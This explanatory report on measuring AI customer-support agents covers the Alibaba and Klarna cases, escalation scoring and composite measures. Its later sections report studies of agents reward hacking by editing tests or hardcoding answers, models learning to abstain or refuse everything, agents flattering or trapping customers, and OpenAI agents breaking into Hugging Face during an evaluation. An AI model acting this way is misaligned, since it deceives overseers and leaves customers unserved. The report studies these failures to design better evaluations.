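Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of the workers to supervise the AI, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. Nobody used the AI for the first two weeks of August, which gave a baseline for each worker. From 15 to 31 August, the AI answered the 302 supervisors' "AI-eligible" chats, which were standard problems that Alibaba thought the AI could handle. These made up 5.8% of all chats. The supervisors could take over at any time, and they still handled the remaining chats.

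| Chats | Duration | Average rating (1 to 5) | Repeat contact within 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-eligible | −16.8% | −0.412 | +2.3 points (not significant) |
| AI-ineligible | −1.8% | +0.091 | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| All | −3.2% | +0.055 (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |

A manager who looked only at the bottom row would have seen slightly faster service and no loss of quality. There were too few AI-eligible chats for their lower ratings to affect the average much, and ratings for the other chats rose. Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute that rise to supervised workers having more attention to spare. When these workers handled an AI-ineligible chat, they switched away from it less often and spent about six seconds less on other things.

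The measures diverged in the experiment, but that isn't evidence that the AI gamed any of them. The AI was following Alibaba's standard procedures, and a program that writes replies almost instantly may well shorten chats even without being rewarded for speed. But a company that judged the AI by handling time alone would have called it a clear success.

Ratings and repeat contact also gave conflicting evidence about quality. Wang, Zhu and colleagues treat repeat contact as the objective measure and suggest that the AI resolved problems about as often, but customers disliked how it communicated. They may be right, but repeat contact would also stay level if more customers gave up, and those customers might well leave low ratings.

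The finding on repeat contact is fairly weak too. The 95% confidence interval for AI-eligible chats runs from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about five points. When the researchers repeated the analysis by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points.

Both measures also have a problem with their baseline. Customers rated only 17% of chats, so the average reflects a small and possibly unusual group. The share of chats rated was similar for both groups of workers, which is somewhat reassuring, but AI-eligible chats were such a small part of the total that a change in who rated them could easily go unnoticed. Of all chats, 43% led to another contact about the same problem within a week, so a single repeat contact is probably a poor guide to whether the agent failed, though changes in the rate may still be informative.

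### When humans took over

A human took over from the AI in about two thirds of its chats. An algorithm forced a handover when it detected a request beyond the AI's abilities (a technical escalation) or signs of frustration (an emotional escalation). Workers could also step in on their own initiative. Wang, Zhu and colleagues matched each of these chats with a similar one that a human had handled throughout, based on factors including the type of problem, the tone of the customer's first message and the worker's past performance.

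The published changes in duration are regression coefficients on the logarithm of duration, which the paper presents as percentages. The two are close for small changes but not for large ones, so the table gives the exact percentage change in brackets.

| How the chat ended | Share of AI's chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% (−48%) | −0.858 | −0.6 points (not significant) |
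| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +19.1% (+21%) | −0.007 (not significant) | +0.4 points (not significant) |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +40.8% (+50%) | −0.928 | +6.0 points |
| Worker stepped in | 12.3% | +9.5% (+10%) | −0.524 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |

A containment rate counts the chats that the AI finished alone as successes. These chats took about half as long as the matched human chats, but their ratings were 0.858 points lower. Weighted by their number, they account for roughly two thirds of the fall in ratings among the AI's chats. Most of the dissatisfaction therefore came from chats in which neither the algorithm nor the worker had identified a reason to intervene.

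In technical escalations, the human took longer, but ratings and repeat contact were about the same as they would have been without the AI. Emotional escalations went much worse. They tended to come late in the chat, when the customer was already annoyed, and the workers who took over put in less effort. These workers sent an average of 8.9 messages, compared with about 10 in the other two kinds of escalation, and were less likely to take the initiative. Wang, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the workers thought these customers were already lost. Workers who stepped in on their own usually did so earlier, with better results.

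These comparisons are weaker evidence than the experiment itself, because Alibaba didn't randomise how a chat ended. An emotional escalation is by definition a chat in which the customer became frustrated, while its matched chat only had to start in a similar way. Some of the 0.928-point fall would probably appear even if the AI had caused none of the frustration. The same bias should make the chats that the AI finished alone look better than they were, since nothing in them triggered an alarm. That makes their low ratings harder to dismiss. Earlier intervention is a plausible remedy, but we can't tell from the data how much it would have helped. The next section covers how to score the decision to escalate.

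The workers' pay may also have affected the results. For AI-ineligible chats, Alibaba based pay on the number of chats multiplied by a quality coefficient, so 100 chats with a coefficient of 1.1 would earn as much as 110 with a coefficient of 1 (illustrative figures). For AI-eligible chats, it paid by volume alone, with no quality bonus even when the worker had to take over from the AI. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts that workers will shift their attention towards the chats where quality raises their pay, and the workers supervising the AI did give those chats more attention. But Alibaba didn't vary the pay rule, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of a lighter workload.

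### Klarna's reversal on AI support

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is perhaps the best-known case of a company that seemed to change its mind about AI support. In February 2024, Klarna (2024) announced that its new assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two thirds of the company's customer-service chats. It said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents, customers were about as satisfied with it as with human agents, repeat inquiries had fallen by 25%, and customers resolved their issues in under 2 minutes instead of 11.

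All these figures come from Klarna, and the assistant and human agents may have handled different kinds of questions. If the assistant mostly took simple questions, it would have been faster and had fewer repeat inquiries even if it was no better than a human at any given question. According to March (2025), in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski later said that AI often handles basic tasks more efficiently, while satisfaction with complex problems tends to be higher with a skilled human.

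Siemiatkowski reversed course in a May 2025 interview with Bloomberg, saying that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor", that this had led to lower quality, and that customers should always be able to reach a human. Ivanova (2025), in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, reports that the new hiring was then a pilot with two freelance agents, and that a spokesperson described the company as "very much still AI-first". Another spokesperson told the trade publication CX Dive that the assistant was still handling two thirds of inquiries.

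Klarna's workforce shrank by about 40% after 2022, according to company results published by Finextra. But in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, an interview from soon after the chatbot's launch, Siemiatkowski said that the customer-service agents worked for outside suppliers, not Klarna. The company needed a little over 2,000 of them instead of 3,000. He also said that the 2022 layoffs, of around 800 people, followed a change in investor sentiment and included no customer-service agents. Many accounts are more dramatic. IBTimes UK's *Klarna Slashed 40% of its Staff for AI* describes the company as "scrambling to rehire humans after customer backlash", and Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* says that it had effectively replaced 700 people with a chatbot.

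Some of the suppliers' staff may well have lost work, and Siemiatkowski still credits AI with much of the later fall in headcount. In February 2026, Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030* reported that he expected the company to shrink from about 3,000 employees to under 2,000, mainly by not replacing people who leave.

It is less clear whether quality fell. Siemiatkowski said it had, and a Forrester analyst told CX Dive that customers complained of generic answers, but gave no figures. CX Dive also noted that, in the same month as the Bloomberg interview, Klarna reported that satisfaction had held steady while customer-service cost per transaction had fallen from $0.32 to $0.19 over two years. Both claims could be true if satisfaction rose for simple questions and fell for complex ones, because an average would hide the difference, as it did at Alibaba.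 Klarna hasn't released the data needed to check this.

The savings are uncertain too. In its filing for a stock-market listing, Klarna credited the assistant with saving $39 million in 2024, according to The Information. Figures from the filing in Fintech Takes show that customer service and operations costs fell by $37 million that year, but they had already fallen by $47 million in 2023, before the assistant launched. By the third quarter of 2025, Klarna put the total saving at $60 million, yet CX Dive reports that these costs had risen to $50 million for the quarter, from $42 million a year earlier. Revenue grew faster than these costs, so the assistant may still have saved money compared with what Klarna would have spent without it. But nobody can observe what Klarna would have spent, and Siemiatkowski told CBS News that the original $40 million estimate was the difference between the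 company's budget for outside suppliers and what it now expected to pay them.

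## How to measure whether an agent escalates correctly

A handoff rate doesn't show whether the right conversations reached a human. Rewarding a low rate amounts to rewarding containment, which gives the agent a reason to trap customers who need a human. If the company rewards a high rate, the agent scores best by handing off every customer and doing nothing else.

A target between the two doesn't solve the problem. In the running example, 30 of the 100 customers need a human, so the company might aim for a rate of 30%. The careful agent hits this target, but so would an agent that handed over 30 customers at random. On average, only 9 of those 30 would need a human, and 21 customers who do need one would be left with the agent.

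An agent that does nothing can also pass tasks by accident. τ-bench, a test of AI support agents in a simulated airline and shop, mainly checks whether the customer database ends up in the right state. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that stopped immediately passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, because the correct outcome of those tasks was an unchanged database. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) later found that an empty run still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks.

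### A table of escalation decisions

The company can use a two-by-two table instead of a rate, sorting conversations by whether the customer needed a human and whether the agent handed them over. Two of the cells are correct decisions and two are errors. Each row below lists the four cells of one such table.

| Policy (illustrative figures) | Needed a human, handed over | Needed a human, kept | Didn't need one, handed over | Didn't need one, kept | Correct decisions |
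|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | 28 | 2 | 2 | 68 | 96 |
| Fast closer | 0 | 30 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| Over-escalator | 30 | 0 | 60 | 10 | 40 |

*SCOPE* (2026), which turns written policies into automatic checks, includes an escalation check for customer service. One test determines whether escalation was warranted, another determines whether the agent's final reply escalated, and the agent passes if the two results match. Giving the customer a phone number doesn't count as escalation, so an agent can't pass by doing only that when it should have escalated.

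Counting correct decisions ranks the careful agent first, but also ranks the fast closer well above the over-escalator, even though the fast closer costs more than twice as much. The count treats a needless handover and a missed one as equally bad. At the prices used earlier, a needless handover wastes $6 of a human's time, while a missed one costs $14 (the $20 loss from an unsolved problem minus the $6 the company would have spent on the human). The fast closer also gets credit for not handing over 70 customers it could have helped, although it solves only 40 of their problems.

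The total cost of each policy distinguishes these failures. Even a perfect agent would cost $230, which is $50 for handling 100 conversations plus $180 for 30 handovers.

| Policy (illustrative figures) | Perfect agent's cost | Missed handovers | Needless handovers | Solvable problems left unsolved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful agent | $230 | $28 | $12 | $60 | $330 |
| Fast closer | $230 | $420 | $0 | $600 | $1,250 |
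| Over-escalator | $230 | $0 | $360 | $0 | $590 |

More than half of the fast closer's excess cost is unrelated to escalation, so a company that uses an escalation score should also count solved problems.

Developers often report precision and recall instead. Precision is the share of handovers that were needed, and recall is the share of needed handovers that the agent made. Both are 93% for the careful agent, while the over-escalator has a recall of 100% and a precision of 33%. *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports scores above 90% on both for an AI agent that sorts customers' cases. Neither measure includes the customers who didn't need a human and stayed with the agent, and a company still has to decide how to weigh precision against recall.

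### When an agent should escalate

The table judges decisions with hindsight, but an agent has to decide before it knows whether its answer will work. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a rule for this. Let p be the agent's chance of being right, c_ℓ the cost of a human's labour and c_w the cost of a wrong answer. Escalating costs c_ℓ. Acting costs nothing if the agent is right and c_w if it is wrong, or (1 − p)c_w on average. Escalating is therefore cheaper when

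c_ℓ < (1 − p)c_w, which is the same as p < 1 − c_ℓ/c_w.

If escalating to a human costs $6 and an error costs $20, the agent should act only if its chance of being right is above a threshold of 0.7. With a 60% chance, it would lose $8 on average by acting, so it should escalate. With an 80% chance, it would lose $4 on average, so it should act. The $0.50 for handling the conversation doesn't affect the threshold, because the company pays it either way. If an unsolved problem cost $72, the threshold would rise to about 0.92.

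Even an agent that follows this rule perfectly will have some decisions counted as errors in the two-by-two table. If it keeps a hundred conversations that each have an 80% chance of success, about 20 will fail, even though keeping each one was the right decision. A company should therefore judge escalation over many conversations, and be wary of changing the agent's instructions after a single bad one.

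A training reward also sets a threshold, even if the designer didn't choose one. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a common reward of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining favours abstaining whenever the chance of being right is below 50%. If a wrong answer scores −λ instead, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ), so the support company would need a penalty of about 2.3 to get a threshold of 0.7.

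These formulas assume that whoever takes over will be right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small AI model that can hand its work to a larger one, and allows for the helper's mistakes. If the helper is right with probability q, the threshold for an agent that has finished its work becomes

q − (cost of escalating / cost of an error).

If the company's human staff solved only 90% of the problems they received, the threshold would fall from 0.7 to 0.6. The agent should then keep some harder cases, because handing them over would be worth less.

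The rule also depends on how well the agent knows its own chances. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that an agent that always overestimates its chance of success by 10 percentage points behaves as if its threshold were 10 points lower. Shaikh gives a limit on what such errors can cost. If the agent uses the cost-minimising threshold, then

average excess cost ≤ cost of an error × average error in the estimated chance.

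For the support agent, an average error of 10 percentage points could raise costs by at most $2 per conversation. The actual increase would usually be smaller, because an error only matters if it changes the decision. An agent that estimates 95% when the true figure is 85% still makes the right decision.

The damaging errors are the ones an agent makes confidently. Shaikh simulated these by making as many as 30% of the failing cases look like successes. Accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the escalation rate fell from 47% to 37%. Under a measure that rewards a low escalation rate, the agent's score would have improved as its accuracy fell.

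### Whether language models escalate at the right point

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on records of real human decisions. The models predicted whether guests would cancel hotel bookings, whether a lender would approve loans, whether readers would find Wikipedia comments toxic, and which of two films a viewer would prefer. A fifth task used moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. In each task, the model first made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate. In most runs, the prompt also included the accuracy of a simple statistical rule in similar cases, so the researchers could vary how confident the model should be.

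For each model, they estimated the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time. This implicit threshold was about 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for the smaller GPT-5-nano. It was 56% for one Qwen model and 81% for a much larger one from the same family. Two models had thresholds above 100%, which means that, according to the fitted line, they would escalate more than half the time even at 100% accuracy. None of these thresholds was wrong, because the standard prompt didn't mention costs. But at the support company's prices, a model with a threshold of 56% would save $6 on some conversations by accepting an expected loss of almost $9, and one with a threshold of 91% would spend $6 on some conversations to avoid an expected loss of about $2.

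The researchers also removed the statement about accuracy and inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated. They found overconfidence in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition, or 66%. Averages can hide these errors. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an inferred confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on some loan decisions and overestimated it by as much as 27 points on some toxicity decisions.

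They then tried to move two of the models to a 75% threshold, which is right if an error costs four times as much as an escalation. The table gives the share of decisions that followed the cost-minimising rule.

| Change to the set-up | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| State the relative costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

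Fine-tuning worked better. After training on worked examples of how to calculate the expected cost from the accuracy stated in the prompt, the Qwen model made almost no errors, even on the film task, which it hadn't seen in training. But when the prompt left out the accuracy, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it decided correctly only 48–68% of the time. It had learned to calculate the expected cost but not to estimate its own accuracy, so a support company would probably have to supply that estimate, for example from the agent's past success with each type of problem.

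The tasks were yes-or-no predictions with fixed costs, and the models were mostly small or outdated, so the thresholds won't carry over to a new support agent. The variation within model families is the more useful finding, because it means a company can't assume an upgraded agent will escalate at the same point as the old one.

### How to tell which cases needed a human

All of these scores depend on the label "needed a human", which no support system records directly. The label also depends on the agent. A case that needs a human today may not need one after the company lets the agent issue refunds. If the label means "this agent couldn't solve it", an incompetent agent can score well by handing over everything. The fairest standard is probably whether a good agent with the same permissions could have solved the case.

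**Expert review.** Experienced staff can judge a sample of conversations and recognise cases that company policy reserves for humans. But they already know how each conversation ended, which makes a failure look more predictable than it was. *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026) tells its AI judge to assess the agent only on information it could see at the time, a rule that would also help human reviewers. It also puts appropriate transfers in a separate category from successes and failures. An AI judge is cheaper than experts but less reliable where feelings matter. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, automated and human ratings agreed 76–92% of the time on objective criteria, but only about 60% on qualities such as empathy and frustration.

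**Customers' requests.** A customer's request for a human is a clear signal and easy to collect. But some people ask out of habit before they describe a problem the agent could solve quickly, while others don't know they can ask, or give up before they do. An agent can also reduce the number of requests by never mentioning that humans are available. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026) describes a support system that treats a request as evidence to weigh against the state of the conversation, not as proof that the customer needs a human. This avoids some needless handovers, but it also gives the system a way to refuse people. A company that promises access to a human should count every ignored request as an error, even if the agent could have solved the problem.

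**Later outcomes** can reveal some mistakes. If a customer comes back about the same problem, the agent probably should have handed it over or done a better job. But once a human takes over, the company never finds out whether the agent would have succeeded, so this measure can't detect needless handovers, and an agent that escalates too often would look perfect on it. Outcomes can also mislead when the agent should refuse a request, because a customer who comes back angry after a correct refusal didn't necessarily need a human. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses a successor to τ-bench in which many tasks require a refusal, and notes that scores based on outcomes and scores based on behaviour diverge on these tasks.

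**Random handover.** The company can randomly pick a small share of the conversations the agent would have kept, give them to humans, and compare the results with those the agent did keep. Because the choice is random, the difference is an unbiased estimate of how much better humans would have done. It doesn't show which customers needed a human, and if the agent rarely fails, the company will need a large sample. To detect needless handovers, the company would also have to let the agent keep some conversations it tried to escalate. That could harm customers, so the company might limit this test to minor problems and have a human check the agent's replies before they go out.

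*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (Palomba, Pugnana and colleagues, 2024) shows how a company can measure the effect of handing cases to humans without randomising. If the company has both the machine's answer and the human's for each case the machine passed on, it can work out the effect of every handover. If it has only the human's, it can compare cases just above and below the cutoff. With a cutoff of 70%, for example, it could compare conversations where the agent's confidence was 69% and 71%, which should be almost identical except for who handled them. This comparison provides little information about cases far from the cutoff, including the ones the agent was most confident about.

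No label is good enough to use alone, so a company could reasonably use outcomes to find missed handovers, experts to find needless ones, and a small random sample to check both.

### Timing and the quality of the handover

The two-by-two table gives the same credit to an agent that escalates a billing dispute in its first reply as to one that argues for twenty minutes before escalating. In the Alibaba experiment, Wang, Zhu and colleagues found that workers had the worst results when they took over from the AI after a customer had become frustrated. Timing is therefore worth measuring separately.

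*Time to Transfer* (2020) proposes a score for how well an agent times handovers to human staff. Human labels mark the message at which a handover should happen, and a handover within a set number of messages of that point still gets some credit. Ordinary accuracy measures would treat a handover one message early as a complete mistake. A company can adjust a weight to make the score stricter on late handovers if it cares more about customers' patience, or on early ones if human staff are scarce. The score also gives credit for correctly completing a conversation without a handover.

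The best time to escalate depends on the task. *The Handoff Tax* (2026) compares different points for handing work from a cheap AI model to a more expensive one. On coding tasks, early handovers scored 96.0 at a cost of $0.052 each, while late ones scored 94.0 at less than half the cost. When the task was to turn data into text, early handovers scored 49.3 and late ones 45.6. Late handovers seem to do more harm when the first model has already produced part of the final product. In customer support, waiting also takes up the customer's time and can frustrate them, so the case for late escalation is weaker there than these figures suggest.

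Waiting does give the agent more evidence. Shaikh tested early handover on 257 programming tasks, with a small model that could pass its work to a larger one. At the start of an attempt, estimates of whether the small model would succeed were hardly better than guessing, but they improved as it worked. A policy that handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, raised accuracy from 62.3% to 74.7%. It generated about as many words as the small model alone, though the larger model's words would normally cost more. The larger model failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong, so handing over would not have helped with almost half of them. The experiment used one pair of models and a single run.

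An agent can escalate the right customer at the right moment but pass on only the customer's name. To measure the quality of the handover, the company could track how often the human asks for something the customer has already provided, or how much longer the human takes with an escalated customer than with a similar one who came to them directly. Asking the human to rate the agent's summary is easier, but an agent trained on those ratings might learn to leave out its own mistakes.

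### When a way out reduces gaming

When an agent can get credit only by cheating, giving it a legitimate way to stop can reduce the pressure to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave coding agents tests that contradicted their instructions, so that they could pass only by cheating. When agents were also allowed to flag a task for a human and stop, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9%, and that of o3, another OpenAI model, fell from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

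Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested the idea on eight newer models from five companies. The agents had to solve nine programming problems with faulty tests, most of which rejected some correct solutions. Some agents had a tool for reporting a problem to a human reviewer, some had a written policy against reward hacking, and some had both. Each condition had 360 attempts. Gomez counted an attempt as hacking if the agent wrote expected answers directly into its program or edited the tests.

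| Condition | Attempts with hacking |
|---|---|
| No tool or policy | 23.6% |
| One short instruction not to hack | 16.9% |
| Escalation tool only | 15.0% |
| Written policy only | 9.7% |
| Tool and policy | 5.3% |

With both the tool and the policy, six of the eight models stopped hacking. The two exceptions were Google models. Gemini 3.1 Pro's hacking rate fell from 55.6% of attempts to 24.4%. Gemini 3.5 Flash hacked slightly more often with either the tool or the policy alone than with neither, and only the two together lowered its rate, from 24.4% to 17.8%.

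The agents don't seem to have used the tool to avoid work. They solved about the same share of problems with both measures (52.5%) as with neither (50.6%), although the study could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. The agents correctly identified the fault in the tests in 153 of 154 reports. On Gomez's reporting form, the agent explains what makes the problem difficult, what it has tried and what the reviewer should look at. The form would also be a good template for a support agent's handover note.

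It is less clear how much of the improvement came from being able to escalate, because the prompts for agents with the tool also said that escalating was "always preferable to gaming the tests". The wording of the combined condition differed in other ways too. Gomez tested only models that had hacked in at least 8% of screening attempts, and seems to have reused most of those attempts as the baseline, which could exaggerate the fall in hacking for models that only just qualified. The exact figures could easily change on another set of problems, because there were only nine and their baseline hacking rates ranged from 2.5% to 77.5%.

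Some evidence from a real incident suggests that it matters whether agents have a safe way to exit a task. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation that included tasks they couldn't complete as configured. Gomez reports that OpenAI's review listed "difficult tasks without a safe exit" as one of four contributing patterns. A handover is the equivalent exit for a support agent that can't issue a refund, and a company that penalises every handover takes that exit away.

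### When abstaining becomes the exploit

An agent can game the measure by escalating or not answering if doing so doesn't lower its reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward depended on citations, legal terms and length, but not on whether the model answered the question. Before training, the model gave a properly formatted answer to 90% of 320 test questions and got 50% of all the questions right. After training with GRPO, those figures fell to 10.9% and 7.2%.

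When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training. With only about 35 answers, this is weak evidence that the model had kept its ability.

Sahoo and Shenk call this strategic abstention, and argue that never committing to an answer is optimal if the reward doesn't penalise it. But their argument shows only that leaving out the answer doesn't lower the reward, since an equally long reply that included one would score about the same. The experiment's length limit may also explain the missing answers. The prompt asked for the answer at the end, but replies were cut off at 256 tokens (short pieces of text), and the reward kept rising for lengths beyond that. By the end of training, replies reached the limit, so many may have been cut off before giving an answer. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from a learned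 preference for not committing. They suggest rewarding correct answers, penalising missing ones, asking for the answer first, and capping the reward for length.

A support agent rewarded for replies that look thorough could do much the same by sending long, sympathetic messages that neither solve the problem nor hand it to a human. The two-by-two table would record these customers as kept, and would count the decision as correct for anyone who didn't need a human.

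Penalising wrong answers can cause a similar collapse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studies the reward scheme described above, in which abstaining scores 0. A rational agent would abstain only below the threshold, but the paper proves that, under certain conditions, training can push a model towards refusing everything. One condition is that answering every question would lose points on average. With the support company's penalty of 2.3, an agent that could solve fewer than 70 of the 100 problems would meet this condition. Another is that the model's decisions are linked, so that learning to refuse hard questions also makes it refuse easy ones. Its average reward rises towards zero as it stops answering, so the training curve appears to show improvement.

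GRPO adds a further problem because it scales each reward by the spread of rewards within its group. If seven of eight attempts abstain and one answers, that answer's advantage is +2.6 if it is right and −2.6 if it is wrong, however large the penalty for a wrong answer. The model then learns as if the threshold were 50%, whatever threshold the designer chose.

Che and colleagues found that within ten training steps, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions it could still solve. In a single run, a larger model recovered late in training. They propose making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and rewarding it for both correct answers and accurate confidence. The designer applies the confidence threshold only when the model goes into use. A support company could then change the threshold when its staff costs changed, without retraining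 the agent.

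## How satisfaction, cost and correct escalation are combined into one measure

A support agent can game satisfaction, cost or correct escalation if the company scores it on only one of them. A composite measure combines all three into one score or decision rule, so an agent that games one component should lose credit on another. This depends on what affects each component, how the company combines them and how much weight each one gets.

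### What a second measure adds

In the effort model used earlier, an agent divides its effort between speed and diagnosis. Their true values are f = (1, 3), respectively, but the company's measure uses the weights g = (3, 1). Even the best incentive based on that measure achieves a surplus of only 1.8 out of a possible 5.

Suppose the company adds a second measure, h = (0, 1), which responds only to diagnosis. For example, experts might check whether the agent found the real cause of each problem. If the company pays 1/3 per point on g and 8/3 per point on h, the agent's effort is

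(1/3)(3, 1) + (8/3)(0, 1) = (1, 3).

This is the first best, with a surplus of 5. Much of the gain comes from h being a better measure than g, since h alone could achieve 4.5.

Diagnosis is worth three times as much as speed, but h gets eight times the weight of g because g already rewards speed heavily. A manager who instead weighted the measures by importance, with 1 for g and 3 for h, would get effort of (3, 4) and a surplus of 2.5, half the maximum.

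Feltham and Xie (1994) derived the best weights for any number of measures. Budde (2007), in *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard*, applies their model to an agent who doesn't mind risk. If each column of a matrix Y lists how strongly one measure responds to each activity, the best weights are

(YᵀY)⁻¹Yᵀf.

These weights bring the combined measure as close to f as the available measures allow. The share of the first-best surplus it achieves is again the squared cosine of the angle between it and f.

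The combination can match f exactly only if the measures together cover everything the company values and the company can cancel out whatever else affects them. Suppose a third activity, keeping customers informed about delays, is worth 2 per unit and affects neither g nor h. The agent won't do any of it, so the company gets a surplus of 5 out of a possible 7.

Suppose instead that the third activity is flattery, which is worth nothing, and that h is a satisfaction survey that rises as much with a unit of flattery as with a unit of diagnosis. The best weights then give a surplus of only about 3.3 out of 5, and the agent puts almost as much effort into flattery as into speed. If the company had another measure that detected flattery, it could restore the first best by giving that measure a weight of −8/3.

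Budde calls a set of measures *balanced* if an agent can't change one of them without also changing another measure or the true value. If the set is balanced and no measure can be calculated from the others, some weighting that uses every measure achieves the first best. Without the second condition, a company could meet the first by using the same faulty measure twice.

So if the company can't use one of the measures in such a set, it can't achieve the first best with the rest. Budde is thinking of measures a court couldn't verify, such as some customer surveys. In training, the missing measure is more likely to be one that takes too long to collect, such as an expert's review of every conversation.

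A new measure is also of little practical use if it responds to nearly the same things as an old one. If h were (3, 1.1), the company could still reach the first best in theory, with weights of about −26.3 on g and +26.7 on h. But no support company knows its measures precisely enough to rely on those weights. If h's response to diagnosis were really 1.05, the agent's effort on diagnosis would fall from 3 to about 1.7.

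A measure can help even if the agent has no influence on it, as with the difficulty of a week's cases. Under Holmstrom's 1979 informativeness principle, an extra measure is valuable if it provides information about the agent's actions that the existing measures don't. In the earlier selection example, half of any excess in a version's score was error. If differences in difficulty caused half of the error's variance and the company adjusted for them, only a third of the excess would be error.

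Meyer (2002) points out in *Rethinking Performance Measurement* that multiple measures give a more complete picture but are hard to combine into one overall judgement. Across firms, he writes, profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and efficiency are only weakly correlated, and sometimes negatively. He argues that if they rose and fell together, any one of them would be enough. Because they don't, a company needs several measures, and it must decide how to weigh them whenever it has to choose between two agents.

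### Choosing the outcome, the unit and the components

The design starts with a statement of the desired outcome, without mentioning any metrics. For the support company, the statement could be that customers get their problems solved within a few days, at a cost the company can afford, and that those who need a human reach one. Managers who disagree about this statement will probably disagree about the weights later, when the reason will be harder to see.

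Next, the company has to choose what to score. A single conversation is the easiest unit, but scoring each one separately hides repeat contacts. Suppose a customer writes on Monday about a missing refund, and the agent promises to look into it. The customer writes again on Wednesday and gets the same promise. On Friday, the agent hands the case to a human, who pays the refund. At the earlier prices, these are three conversations at an average of $2.50 each. If the company instead scores the customer's problem over a week, it counts one problem that cost $7.50 and took five days to solve.

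To score problems over a week, the company must match conversations about the same problem and wait a week for each score. An agent could also promise a reply in eight days, so that the customer's complaint arrives after the period ends. Giving the same score to every agent who works on a problem discourages them from passing it around, but makes each agent's score depend more on the others.

The components should be hard to game at the same time. The company can check this by listing the easiest way to raise the score on each one and how that would affect the others.

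| Component | Cheap way to raise it | Effect on the other components |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Give refunds to anyone who complains | Raises cost, if the company counts refunds |
| Satisfaction | Flatter customers | None |
| Low cost | Close conversations early | Lowers satisfaction and misses customers who need a human |
| Correct escalation | Write notes that make every handover look necessary | Raises cost |

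Most of these exploits lower another component, but flattery doesn't. The company could penalise it directly, or replace the survey with one that flattery affects less.

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, took the first approach with language models that answer multiple-choice medical questions. The models were supposed to reason in one marked section and answer in another. Earlier research had found that models trained this way sometimes stated the answer without reasoning, or put their reasoning in the wrong place. Tarek and Beheshti therefore used the reward

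(weight × correctness) − (weight × early-answer penalty) − (weight × format penalty).

The early-answer penalty applies when the reasoning section is too similar to phrases such as "the correct answer is". The format penalty applies when the model writes too many words before that section.

Tarek and Beheshti report less reward hacking and good accuracy compared with their baselines. But each penalty covers an already known exploit, and a model might avoid the first penalty by revealing the answer in different words. Their published formula for correctness also does not specify a value for a correct answer in the wrong format, although this is one of the cases they wanted to discourage.

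A company could keep adding penalties, but too many components make a composite hard to understand. Meyer writes that firms commonly have 50 to 60 top-level measures. He suggests about six, though he admits that this number is arbitrary.

### Putting the components on common scales

The company can't add a rating out of five to a cost in dollars, so it has to convert the components to a common scale. In this example, each runs from 0 to 1:

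- Satisfaction is (average rating − 1) / 4, so a rating of 4.4 out of 5 becomes 0.85.
- Cheapness is 1 − (cost per conversation − $0.50) / $6. It is 1 if no customer reaches a human and 0 if every customer does.
- Correct escalation is the share of correct decisions in the two-by-two table of the previous section.

| Policy (illustrative scores) | Satisfaction | Cheapness | Correct escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
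| Fast closer | 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Careful agent | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.96 |
| Over-escalator | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Cheapness counts only the costs of handling and escalation, not the $20 loss from an unsolved problem. Handling costs the same for every conversation, so cheapness depends only on the containment rate, the share of conversations that are not escalated to a human. A company that weights cheapness heavily is mostly rewarding its agent for keeping customers away from humans.

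### Five ways to combine the scores

These three policies are easy to tell apart. A fourth, the corner-cutter, escalates 20 of the 30 customers who need a human and closes the other 10 conversations without solving the customer's problem. Otherwise, it solves problems as well as the careful agent and makes no needless handovers. It scores 0.72 for satisfaction, 0.80 for cheapness and 0.90 for correct escalation. At the earlier prices, it costs $470 per 100 conversations, compared with $330 for the careful agent.

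The company could combine the scores with any of these aggregation rules:

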